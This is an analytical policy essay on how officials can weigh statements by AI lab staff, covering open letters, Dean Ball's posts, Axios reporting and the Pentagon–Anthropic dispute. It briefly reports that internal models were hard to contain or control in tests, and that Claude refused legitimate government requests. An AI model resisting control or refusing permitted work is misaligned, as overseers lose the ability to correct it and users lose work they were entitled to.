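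The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. A sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma might well choose a short delay, because a longer one would let competitors overtake it, but so might a company that mainly wanted good publicity before a debate in Congress. The six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity, since the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so its investors may not have expected the delays to do much harm, though the rise could have had other causes.

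Officials will learn more if Anthropic keeps the delays when a competitor releases a better model, and if its outside evaluators confirm this. METR already has an agreement to assess the company's models and safety practices. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding supports Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down, and officials can give it weight without judging his motives.

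### When an employer's endorsement helps

An employer's support makes it easier for staff to sign a letter, so each signature is weaker evidence of what the signer believes. For example, if an official thinks an employee is as likely as not to be seriously worried about AI, seeing the employee's name on a letter should raise that estimate less when the employer supports the letter.

| Employer's position | Chance that a worried employee signs | Chance that an unworried employee signs | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a signatory is worried |
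|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the letter | 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% |
| Takes no position | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| Endorses the letter | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% |

A letter collects far more names when the employer supports it, but each name means much less. The SB 1047 statement had fewer than a tenth as many signatories as *Pacing the Frontier*, but an OpenAI employee who signed it contradicted the company. Staff who oppose their own employer don't always take the same kind of risk, though. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, which supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. They urged their employers to keep refusing the same demands.

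The company's endorsement can also strengthen the letter, because when a lab confirms something that makes it look worse, an official no longer has to choose between the staff's account and management's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a statement that competition discourages companies from slowing down, so an official can now quote that statement to either company when it promises to pause if a model becomes too dangerous. Support from competitors helps too. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September, and it is unlikely that all four were trying to gain an advantage over one another. They could still have shared an interest in rules that kept smaller companies out.

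Endorsement helps least when the letter asks little of the company. On the day Amodei proposed his legislation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that they named no role for government, waiting period or means of enforcement. Only Amodei had described a law that could stop his own company from training a model, though readers could easily have counted both essays as support for slowing down.

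An executive's endorsement can also make a letter less persuasive to officials who distrust that executive. In October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said that people can't trust billionaires to keep them safe. Either might have been more open to the same warning from an engineer whose boss disagreed with it.

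The personal comments beneath *Pacing the Frontier* avoid some of these problems, because the commenters chose their own words and were not speaking for their companies. When the list had 1,171 names, only 76 signatories had added a comment. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that labs should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The shared text asked nothing of the labs, so an official who wants to know what a signatory would require of their own employer would do better to start with the comments than with the names.

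## When an employee's view is taken for the company's

Officials almost automatically treat a chief executive's view as the company's position, even when the executive was writing only to colleagues, as Amodei was in a memo that leaked during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Doing the same with less senior employees is riskier, because officials may punish a company for an opinion that its leaders reject. But if officials discount what these employees say, they may miss an unusually frank account of what the company wants.

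A speaker's rank and job help show whether a view is the company's, because a head of policy helps decide the company's position and a software engineer usually doesn't. Whether the topic is part of the speaker's work also matters, but an expert's view can still be personal. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, for example, was about his own field, but he gave it as his personal view.

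An official can look at how the company responded to an employee's remark. A specific denial is useful because officials can quote it back to the company later. Silence usually means little, since a company with thousands of employees can't answer every post. It means more if a senior person made the remark, reporters asked about it, and the company still said nothing.

The best way to tell whether an employee's remark reflects the company's position is usually to compare it with the company's conduct, including what it lobbies for, signs and builds. Even this can mislead, because the same conduct may fit several positions.

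### Dean Ball joins OpenAI

In June 2026 OpenAI hired Dean Ball, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI policy, to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Ball had been a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, welcomed him and said, "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing."

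Ball described the terms of his new job at OpenAI in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*. Nobody at the company would approve or edit his newsletter, X posts or forthcoming book, and he could publicly disagree with OpenAI. The exceptions included lawsuits, future products and confidential plans. He expected to adjust his tone to the job, but said the choice would be his. He wrote that he could not have accepted the job without this independence.

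According to the same announcement, Ball's team would report to Kwon and shape OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risk and on the labs' relationship with the federal government, including proposals for legislation. Officials would struggle to separate Ball from his employer because anything he wrote about AI policy in his own time would also be about his job.

On June 26, before he started, Ball published a 35-point essay, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He argued that the president's executive order on testing AI models was officially voluntary but had in practice created a licensing system, and that even the administration didn't know what a lab had to do to get a licence. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he accepted the catastrophic risks were real but warned the policy would "break the AI industry within three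 to six months". He wanted the government to certify private auditors instead of approving individual models. The auditors would check each lab against its own published safety framework.

He also wrote, "Nobody I know in the Trump administration has any frontier AI experience." Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, which covers AI in business, suspects this passage angered officials most.

Ball stressed that the essay gave his own views, and reading it as OpenAI's position would have been a mistake. He didn't work there yet, and what the company did soon afterwards didn't closely match his proposals. In July OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that was weaker than the version Anthropic supported and apparently lacked that version's requirement for independent testing every six months, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But when the essay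 appeared, the government was limiting the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the company stood to gain if officials accepted his criticism. An official could reasonably guess that OpenAI's leaders liked at least that part of the essay.

### The post about Kimi K3

On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American systems and was open-weight, so anyone could download its weights. Ball posted about it on X the next day, 11 days into his new job. Another X user, onusoz (2026), copied the full text of his post.

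Ball guessed that the Trump administration would eventually see an advantage in creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Agencies could do this without a ban, by issuing informal guidance that spread doubt, such as a warning that the models might contain backdoors. Companies in regulated industries would then stop using them. He wrote that the guidance "needn't be that well justified".

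David Sacks asked whether OpenAI's Dean Ball was advocating regulatory capture, since OpenAI would benefit if American companies avoided its Chinese competitors. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*. Michael was disputing Ball's point that several agencies, including the Pentagon, had already blocked their staff from using Chinese AI, and that this sent a message to regulated companies. Ball then wrote that he had not meant to recommend "ill-justified soft-law discouragement" of Chinese models.

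The post can be read as a forecast or a recommendation. Ball introduces the idea with "I would guess" and ends with "I'd assume they will do some version of this," as someone making a forecast would. He also said he might be comfortable with open-weight models at this level of risk. But in between he seemed to be giving instructions ("You just need to direct every agency"), and he described a moderate version as "a happy middle ground". The technology business newsletter Newcomer wrote that Ball "expected (wanted?)" the government to do this, and called him an "OpenAI policy leader".

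Ball's rank and job made it reasonable to suspect that he was describing what OpenAI wanted, but two remarks in his post make that less likely. OpenAI had been warning about distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model), and the US trade representative had said his agency saw Chinese distillation as a form of theft. Ball wrote that he didn't think distillation could explain away Kimi's performance. He also thought that open-weight models this capable made the world only "a bit more dangerous". An employee making OpenAI's case to Washington would probably have left both remarks out.

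OpenAI's response was also at odds with the suspicion. Within days, a spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", and the company signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted that the signatories were acting on principle. OpenAI, for example, might have worried about a government dictating which models companies can offer.

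But the letter was less of a denial than it seemed. It was part of a campaign against a possible ban, and Ball argued that officials could get most of what they wanted without a ban. So a company could have signed the letter while hoping that agencies would quietly discourage the use of Chinese models.

Suppose an official thought there was a 20% chance that OpenAI privately favoured this kind of discouragement. Ball was outspoken before OpenAI hired him, so his post might be only twice as likely if the company agreed with him as if it didn't. In that case, the post should raise the official's estimate to about 33%. If a company that favoured discouragement had a 50% chance of signing the letter, and any other company had a 90% chance, the estimate should fall to about 22% after OpenAI signed.

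OpenAI could have done more by answering Sacks's question directly. If Kwon had said that the company opposed unsupported warnings about Chinese models, officials could have held OpenAI to that position. The company does not appear to have said this.

### What OpenAI stood to lose

The affair threatened both OpenAI's credibility and the administration's goodwill towards it. The question about regulatory capture threatened its credibility because OpenAI was warning policymakers that same month about the risks of powerful open-weight models. An official who heard those warnings could recall that one of the company's policy executives had explained how weakly justified warnings might drive customers away from Chinese models. This would be a reason to ask OpenAI for more evidence, even if Ball had meant only to predict what the government would do.

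The insults were mostly about goodwill. Ball had annoyed the Pentagon long before he joined OpenAI. In February he called its decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk "a psychotic power grab". The administration's allies were also angry with American labs in general that weekend. *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Sacks criticised Anthropic for making the country "less competitive". Michael's outburst is therefore poor evidence of how much damage the post itself did.

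In August the New York Post reported that White House officials thought OpenAI had endangered its relationship with the government by hiring Ball. The article's opening, reproduced in Ground News' *OpenAI Strategist Dean Ball Argues Frontier AI Labs Must Counterbalance State Power*, described a "heated feud" between him and the administration. According to SmarterX, three officials told the Post that Ball had exaggerated his role in writing the administration's AI Action Plan. One called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant." Ball says he was the plan's primary drafter. The officials were anonymous and had a reason to belittle a critic.

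Around the same time, a White House official told Business Insider that Ball was "no longer trusted by the administration", according to Gazetteer SF's *Do you know Ball?*. But the officials who spoke to the Post also said they "want to and continue to work with OpenAI". They seem to have kept their opinion of Ball fairly separate from their dealings with his employer. OpenAI had other sources of goodwill, including Brockman's $26 million gift to a political group supporting Trump.

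Gazetteer SF guessed that Michael was one of the sources for the Post's article, which he had reposted. If so, the article partly continued the July quarrel, and the count of three officials overstates how widely the complaint had spread.

OpenAI replied that Ball's role was research, not lobbying. This may well be true in the legal sense, since he could write policy proposals without meeting legislators on the company's behalf. But it does little to separate his views from OpenAI's, because his team's announced job was to shape the company's policy. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, points out that Ball has repeatedly supported federal preemption of state AI laws, one of OpenAI's main lobbying priorities. He may have supported preemption long before OpenAI hired him. Companies tend to recruit people who already agree with them, so an employee can sincerely say what the company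 would like officials to hear.

Roetzer predicted that the administration would keep up the pressure and that the arrangement might not last. SmarterX added that a quiet exit would mean the pressure had worked. Ball was still head of Strategic Futures on November 25, when Axios quoted him, and does not appear to have left by early December. OpenAI seems to have accepted some political risk to keep him, which makes its promise of independence more believable. A better test would be a public disagreement between Ball and OpenAI's leaders on something the leaders cared about. His November warnings about people ceding control to AI were not such a disagreement, because Sam Altman was making much the same argument.

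### What "some employees" think

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Axios relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at the companies.

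Two dozen sources are enough to show that the discussions happened, but they reveal much less about how many people share the fear. At a lab with 3,000 employees, a persistent reporter could write nearly the same article whether 2% or 60% of them were worried. A source "familiar with discussions" may also be describing a colleague's fear without sharing it.

Officials can't apply the usual tests to unnamed sources because they don't know the sources' rank or work, but they can still use the companies' replies. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company came close to saying its models were fine, so an official should probably give these replies more weight than the number of sources.

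Officials can also investigate the reported difficulty in controlling the models without finding out who talked to Axios. They can ask each company which models escaped or resisted control, what happened, and whether it reported the incidents to the White House under the October demand.

The next day Axios published a story about opinions, which are harder to investigate. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, described a "common view inside Anthropic" that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Further down, the article attributed this to a consensus "among some employees" that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. These claims are quite different, because any group that agrees could be called a consensus among some employees, even if most of their colleagues think they are wrong.

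The headline went further by referring to free will. A person can want an AI system to choose drug doses without wanting to give up free will, or even voting. An official who saw only the headline would have thought that a much larger share of the company held a much more extreme view.

Mills had better evidence about Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who had spoken publicly under his own name. In February Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A slide from several years earlier, which emerged in litigation, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A company document is better evidence of the company's view than an anonymous employee's remark, although an old slide may be a joke or an abandoned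 idea.

Executives at rival companies opposed handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Dean Ball called the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" that is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but added that they don't always think it would be good. All three worked for Anthropic's competitors, so their remarks are weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe.

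Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, sided with him against the slogans. Suleyman's support is meaningful because he also competes with Anthropic.

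Axios stood by its report. It and Amodei could both be right, since he described his own beliefs and some of his employees may think differently. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Axios that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. That reply is more useful to an official, because a government tester could check part of it by seeing whether Claude tries to avoid correction or shutdown. If it doesn't, what some staff privately believe matters less, at least for current models.

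The story could hurt Anthropic politically even if officials never decided who was right. That week Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." Moore could object to the idea of a handover without changing his mind about Anthropic's safety claims.

### Joshua Achiam and the subpoenas

Sometimes an employee openly contradicts what the company is doing, and taking the employee's view for the company's is clearly a mistake. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that had supported California's SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company was fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit and had subpoenaed several of its critics. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and he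 accused it of using the lawsuit to intimidate people who supported regulation.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded on X that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He wrote that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Kwon defended the subpoenas, arguing that Encode had backed Musk's side in court and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding its opponents. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

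Achiam was senior and his job concerned OpenAI's mission, so two of the tests point towards attributing his view to the company. But Kwon had given the company's position and OpenAI had sent the subpoenas, so no official could sensibly have concluded that OpenAI regretted them. Achiam's post was evidence that the tactic had alarmed someone who knew the company well and wanted it to succeed. It did not support Calvin's theory about the motive, because Achiam was reacting to a public account and gave no sign of having helped plan the legal strategy.

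The post is also evidence about whether OpenAI's staff can disagree in public. Achiam evidently thought he was taking a risk, which suggests that colleagues with less standing would have kept quiet. OpenAI does not appear to have punished him, which might have encouraged a few of them to speak up. An official should still be careful about crediting the company for tolerating a critic if it continues the conduct he objected to.

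### One voice or many

A lab that worries its employees' views will be taken for its own can impose message discipline, where only approved people speak about policy and everyone else repeats the agreed line or says nothing. Finance firms already have to supervise much of what their staff tell the public. Message discipline helps officials. If a lab's head of policy tells a committee that the lab supports independent audits, the committee knows whom to question when the lab lobbies against them. Officials also don't have to work out whether an employee's post on X was a forecast, a joke or a proposal.

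The disadvantage of requiring employees to keep to the company's position in public is that their agreement with it becomes worthless as evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is ready for release. At a lab with this requirement, a safety researcher who speaks publicly will say the model is ready whatever they think, so the official should stay at 50%. At a lab where staff disagree openly, the researcher might say so 80% of the time if the model is ready and 30% of the time if it isn't. Hearing the researcher say it is ready should then raise the official's estimate to about 73%.

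Message discipline also doesn't remove disagreement. Some of it will reach reporters anonymously, so officials will read about "some employees" instead of hearing from a named person whose job and reasons they can examine. A lab that silences someone like Ball might avoid one bad week in Washington but would probably get more stories like the two in November.

Open disagreement also creates problems, because officials may hear five opinions from one company and choose whichever suits them. Michael could attack Ball's post as an example of the industry's thinking, while someone else quoted Brockman to show that OpenAI welcomed Chinese models. A company can also exploit the confusion by letting an employee float an unpopular idea, then adopting it if officials like it and calling it a personal view if they don't. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with Ball, but an official who already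 suspected the company of regulatory capture might wonder whether it had.

A lab can get most of the benefits of both approaches by naming someone who must answer for its position and leaving other staff free to contradict that person. This works only if the named person answers the question officials are asking. It also requires managers to tolerate embarrassment. OpenAI's record on this is mixed, since it kept Ball but dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders.

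### What a disclaimer can do

Staff who speak freely usually add that their views are their own. On August 20 Ball's team started a blog on OpenAI's website. In the first post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wrote that AI might let governments use force and raise revenue without needing their people's cooperation, and that the answer was to balance powerful institutions against one another. The post opened with a note that it did not necessarily reflect the views of other employees or of OpenAI as a whole.

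A careful reader who sees the note will know not to quote the post as company policy. The note also makes it easier for OpenAI to disagree with Ball later without seeming to have changed its position. But it can't show that Ball is independent, since OpenAI pays him, chose him to lead the team and hosts the blog. His original promise that nobody would approve his writing covered his newsletter, his X account and his book, so readers can't assume it also covers posts on OpenAI's site.

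People also tend to drop disclaimers when they repeat someone else's statement. Headlines usually name the employer, because "OpenAI strategist" is more interesting than "policy writer", and have no room for a disclaimer. Officials who are angry about a remark may not care about the disclaimer. Ball had announced his independence weeks before the Kimi post, and Sacks still asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture.

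A disclaimer is more believable when the company has a record of letting staff contradict its positions. If Ball's team used the blog to oppose a bill that OpenAI was lobbying for, and its members kept their jobs, officials would have good reason to take the next disclaimer seriously.

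## When a government penalises a lab for its speech

Officials can believe what a lab tells them and still punish it. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating over how the military could use Claude. By early March the government had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether this was punishment for speech.

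### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company said Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control. It also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

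On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if Amodei refused, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the people who worked there "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3.

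The designation is meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. The Pentagon relied partly on a 2018 law that had been used publicly only once before, in 2025, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, according to *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that handles defence spending, objected to using the designation against an American company. In *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), he said that the decision "makes Americans less safe".

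### What the Pentagon believed

The Pentagon seems to have believed much of what Anthropic said about its technology. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting and called the company's concerns "understandable". The government did not dispute this account. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" on a new contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

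Officials also had good reason to believe that Anthropic would keep its two restrictions, because it refused to drop them despite the financial risk. The company later estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. This credibility probably made things worse for Anthropic, because a military has more reason to replace a supplier that it expects to keep refusing.

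Officials rejected Anthropic's account of its motives. Hegseth wrote that the company's "true objective" was to seize a veto over military operations. Michael also doubted Anthropic's claim that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government offered no evidence against the claim and later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". But the government still worried that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

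### What company and staff statements contributed

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He objected to Anthropic's contract terms and to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", citing public statements by the chief executive "and others associated with the company". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in detail only statements by Amodei, who was speaking for Anthropic in at least the most important of them. Its ruling does not identify a post by any ordinary employee as a reason for the designation.

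An executive's private remark also counted against the company. Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active military operation. He later explained that an unnamed executive had made a comment to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in the operation.

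Amodei's leaked staff memo is unlikely to have caused the designation. He wrote it on February 27, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties, as OpenAI was announcing its own Pentagon agreement. He called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater" and told colleagues that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. The news site The Information published the memo on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, which does not mention the memo. Nothing in the record suggests that officials had seen the memo before it was published, although Michael cited the article in court later that month.

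The leak might still have made a settlement harder. Michael sent his hopeful email on the day the memo appeared, and the negotiating emails in the record end that day. But the dates alone don't show that the leak ended the talks, and the California ruling does not say that it did. Amodei apologised for the memo, and on March 5 he wrote that Anthropic saw "no choice" but to go to court, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says It Has No Choice But to Fight Pentagon in Court* (2026).

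Amodei was writing to colleagues, so the memo is fairly good evidence of what he believed that day. It is much weaker evidence of why the Pentagon acted, because he could only infer its reasons from the outside.

### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled mostly for the company. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon.

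| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures reviewed | The designation, Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
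| Main reason the government acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |

Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, and then whether the government would have done the same without it. She noted that the two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and recorded no supply chain concerns. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the press, and carried out the threat the day after Amodei publicly refused. Lin concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example" of the company.

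The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had hired it anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating, acting only when the talks broke down. The majority thought that even Hegseth's insulting post was mainly about the contract.

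In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found the risk to the military credible. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the Pentagon's action. She therefore did not need to decide whether the action was retaliation for speech, and only two of the three appeals judges have given an opinion on that question.

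The majority's timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon did not punish Anthropic simply for supporting AI safety, but weaker evidence that it did not punish the company for quarrelling in public. Amodei's January essay was a general argument, while his February statement rejected a particular demand from Hegseth. That statement was both a refusal and a public criticism, so it is hard to tell which provoked the response.

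On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who filed in support, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported.

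Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the full court does not appear to have decided whether to take it.

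The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Unless a higher court steps in, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but it can't enforce the broader measures that Lin found illegal.

### Choosing a supplier or punishing a critic

A supplier's values can affect whether its product works when the buyer needs it. This is especially true of AI. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to follow a written set of principles. The Pentagon can test a model on many tasks but not on everything that might happen in a war. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If they are right, a buyer has to rely partly on trust in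 the company that made the model, and what that company says about war would be relevant evidence. Lawfare accepted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised real concerns about reliability, but thought Hegseth's response had serious legal problems.

The Pentagon's best example was from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. The incident was less alarming than it sounds, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Still, it confirmed that Claude could refuse a legitimate government request because of limits Anthropic had chosen.

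Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose another AI supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic's lawyer similarly told the appeals court that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon worried that not buying Claude itself would not keep Claude out of products it bought from other contractors. Lin replied that the memo behind the designation never mentioned that problem, and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with it.

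The breadth of the penalty is the best evidence of retaliation. If the government feared that Claude might refuse an order in battle, it could reasonably keep Claude out of weapons systems. But Trump's order covered every agency, including the National Endowment for the Arts. Hegseth's ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government conceded in court that no statute allowed that ban.

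It would also help to know how the Pentagon would have treated a supplier that refused the same term quietly. The government says it would have seen the same risk, but the rulings describe no such supplier to compare with Anthropic. A company that accepted the term and then criticised it in public would be an equally useful comparison. If the Pentagon left that company alone, it probably penalised Anthropic over the contract rather than its speech.

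Lin thought that officials hadn't acted as though they feared sabotage, since they had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude and kept negotiating after the designation. This isn't conclusive, because an official could want to keep Claude and still think it too risky to use without better terms. But the government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, and it is hard to see why officials who believed that would have come so close to signing a contract.

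The order of events is also suspicious. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael wrote the risk assessment the following Monday. The Pentagon's rules give that job to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the official negotiating with Anthropic. The law required Hegseth to consider milder measures, but the record contains no discussion of them. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the formal determination only on March 19, ten days after it sued.

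The Pentagon probably wanted to stop depending on Claude because of the refusal, and its response probably went so far beyond that in large part because of the public criticism. If so, the two rulings are partly compatible, because the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion. They still conflict over what caused the designation.

### Support from rival labs' employees

Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, the letter supporting Anthropic's stand. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, objecting that the company had announced the deal before properly defining its limits. Resigning from a senior job is good evidence that she was sincere, but she ran robotics, so officials would need to ask how much of the agreement she had seen.

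Some employees of the two companies also filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, one in March and another in April, writing in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" about the technology. They warned that the people best placed to understand how others could catastrophically misuse AI might stay silent.

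Lin cited the 38 employees' brief when she found that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The brief probably made little difference to the result, because the government had not disputed that point. The D.C. Circuit's majority also accepted that the exclusion was serious enough to count as retaliation if speech had caused it. The courts disagreed about why officials had acted, and an engineer at Google had no inside knowledge of the officials' reasons.

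Support from a rival's staff can be stronger evidence that a lab is right than support from the lab's own staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 50% chance that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. An Anthropic engineer might defend the company's position 90% of the time if it is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong, so hearing the engineer defend it should raise the official's estimate to 60%. An OpenAI engineer whose employer has just signed a Pentagon deal might publicly agree with Anthropic 30% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. Hearing that engineer agree should raise the official's estimate from 50% to 75%.

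This advantage depends on the question. An OpenAI engineer may know as much as anyone about how often large models make mistakes, but can't say what Amodei told Michael. Rival employees also have a stake in the outcome, because a government that punishes Anthropic could punish their company next. As with other open letters, the signatures aren't fully independent.

### What officials lose

When a government penalises a company for what its people say, managers have a reason to keep their employees quiet. The damage differs from that of an employer retaliating against one critic, because a single remark could lose the whole company a customer. Anthropic's competitors could read in Michael's memo that statements by people "associated with the company" had counted against it, and could see that an executive's private question had too. A manager might reasonably tell staff not to ask such questions,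 but a question about whether a model suits an operation may be the first sign that it doesn't.

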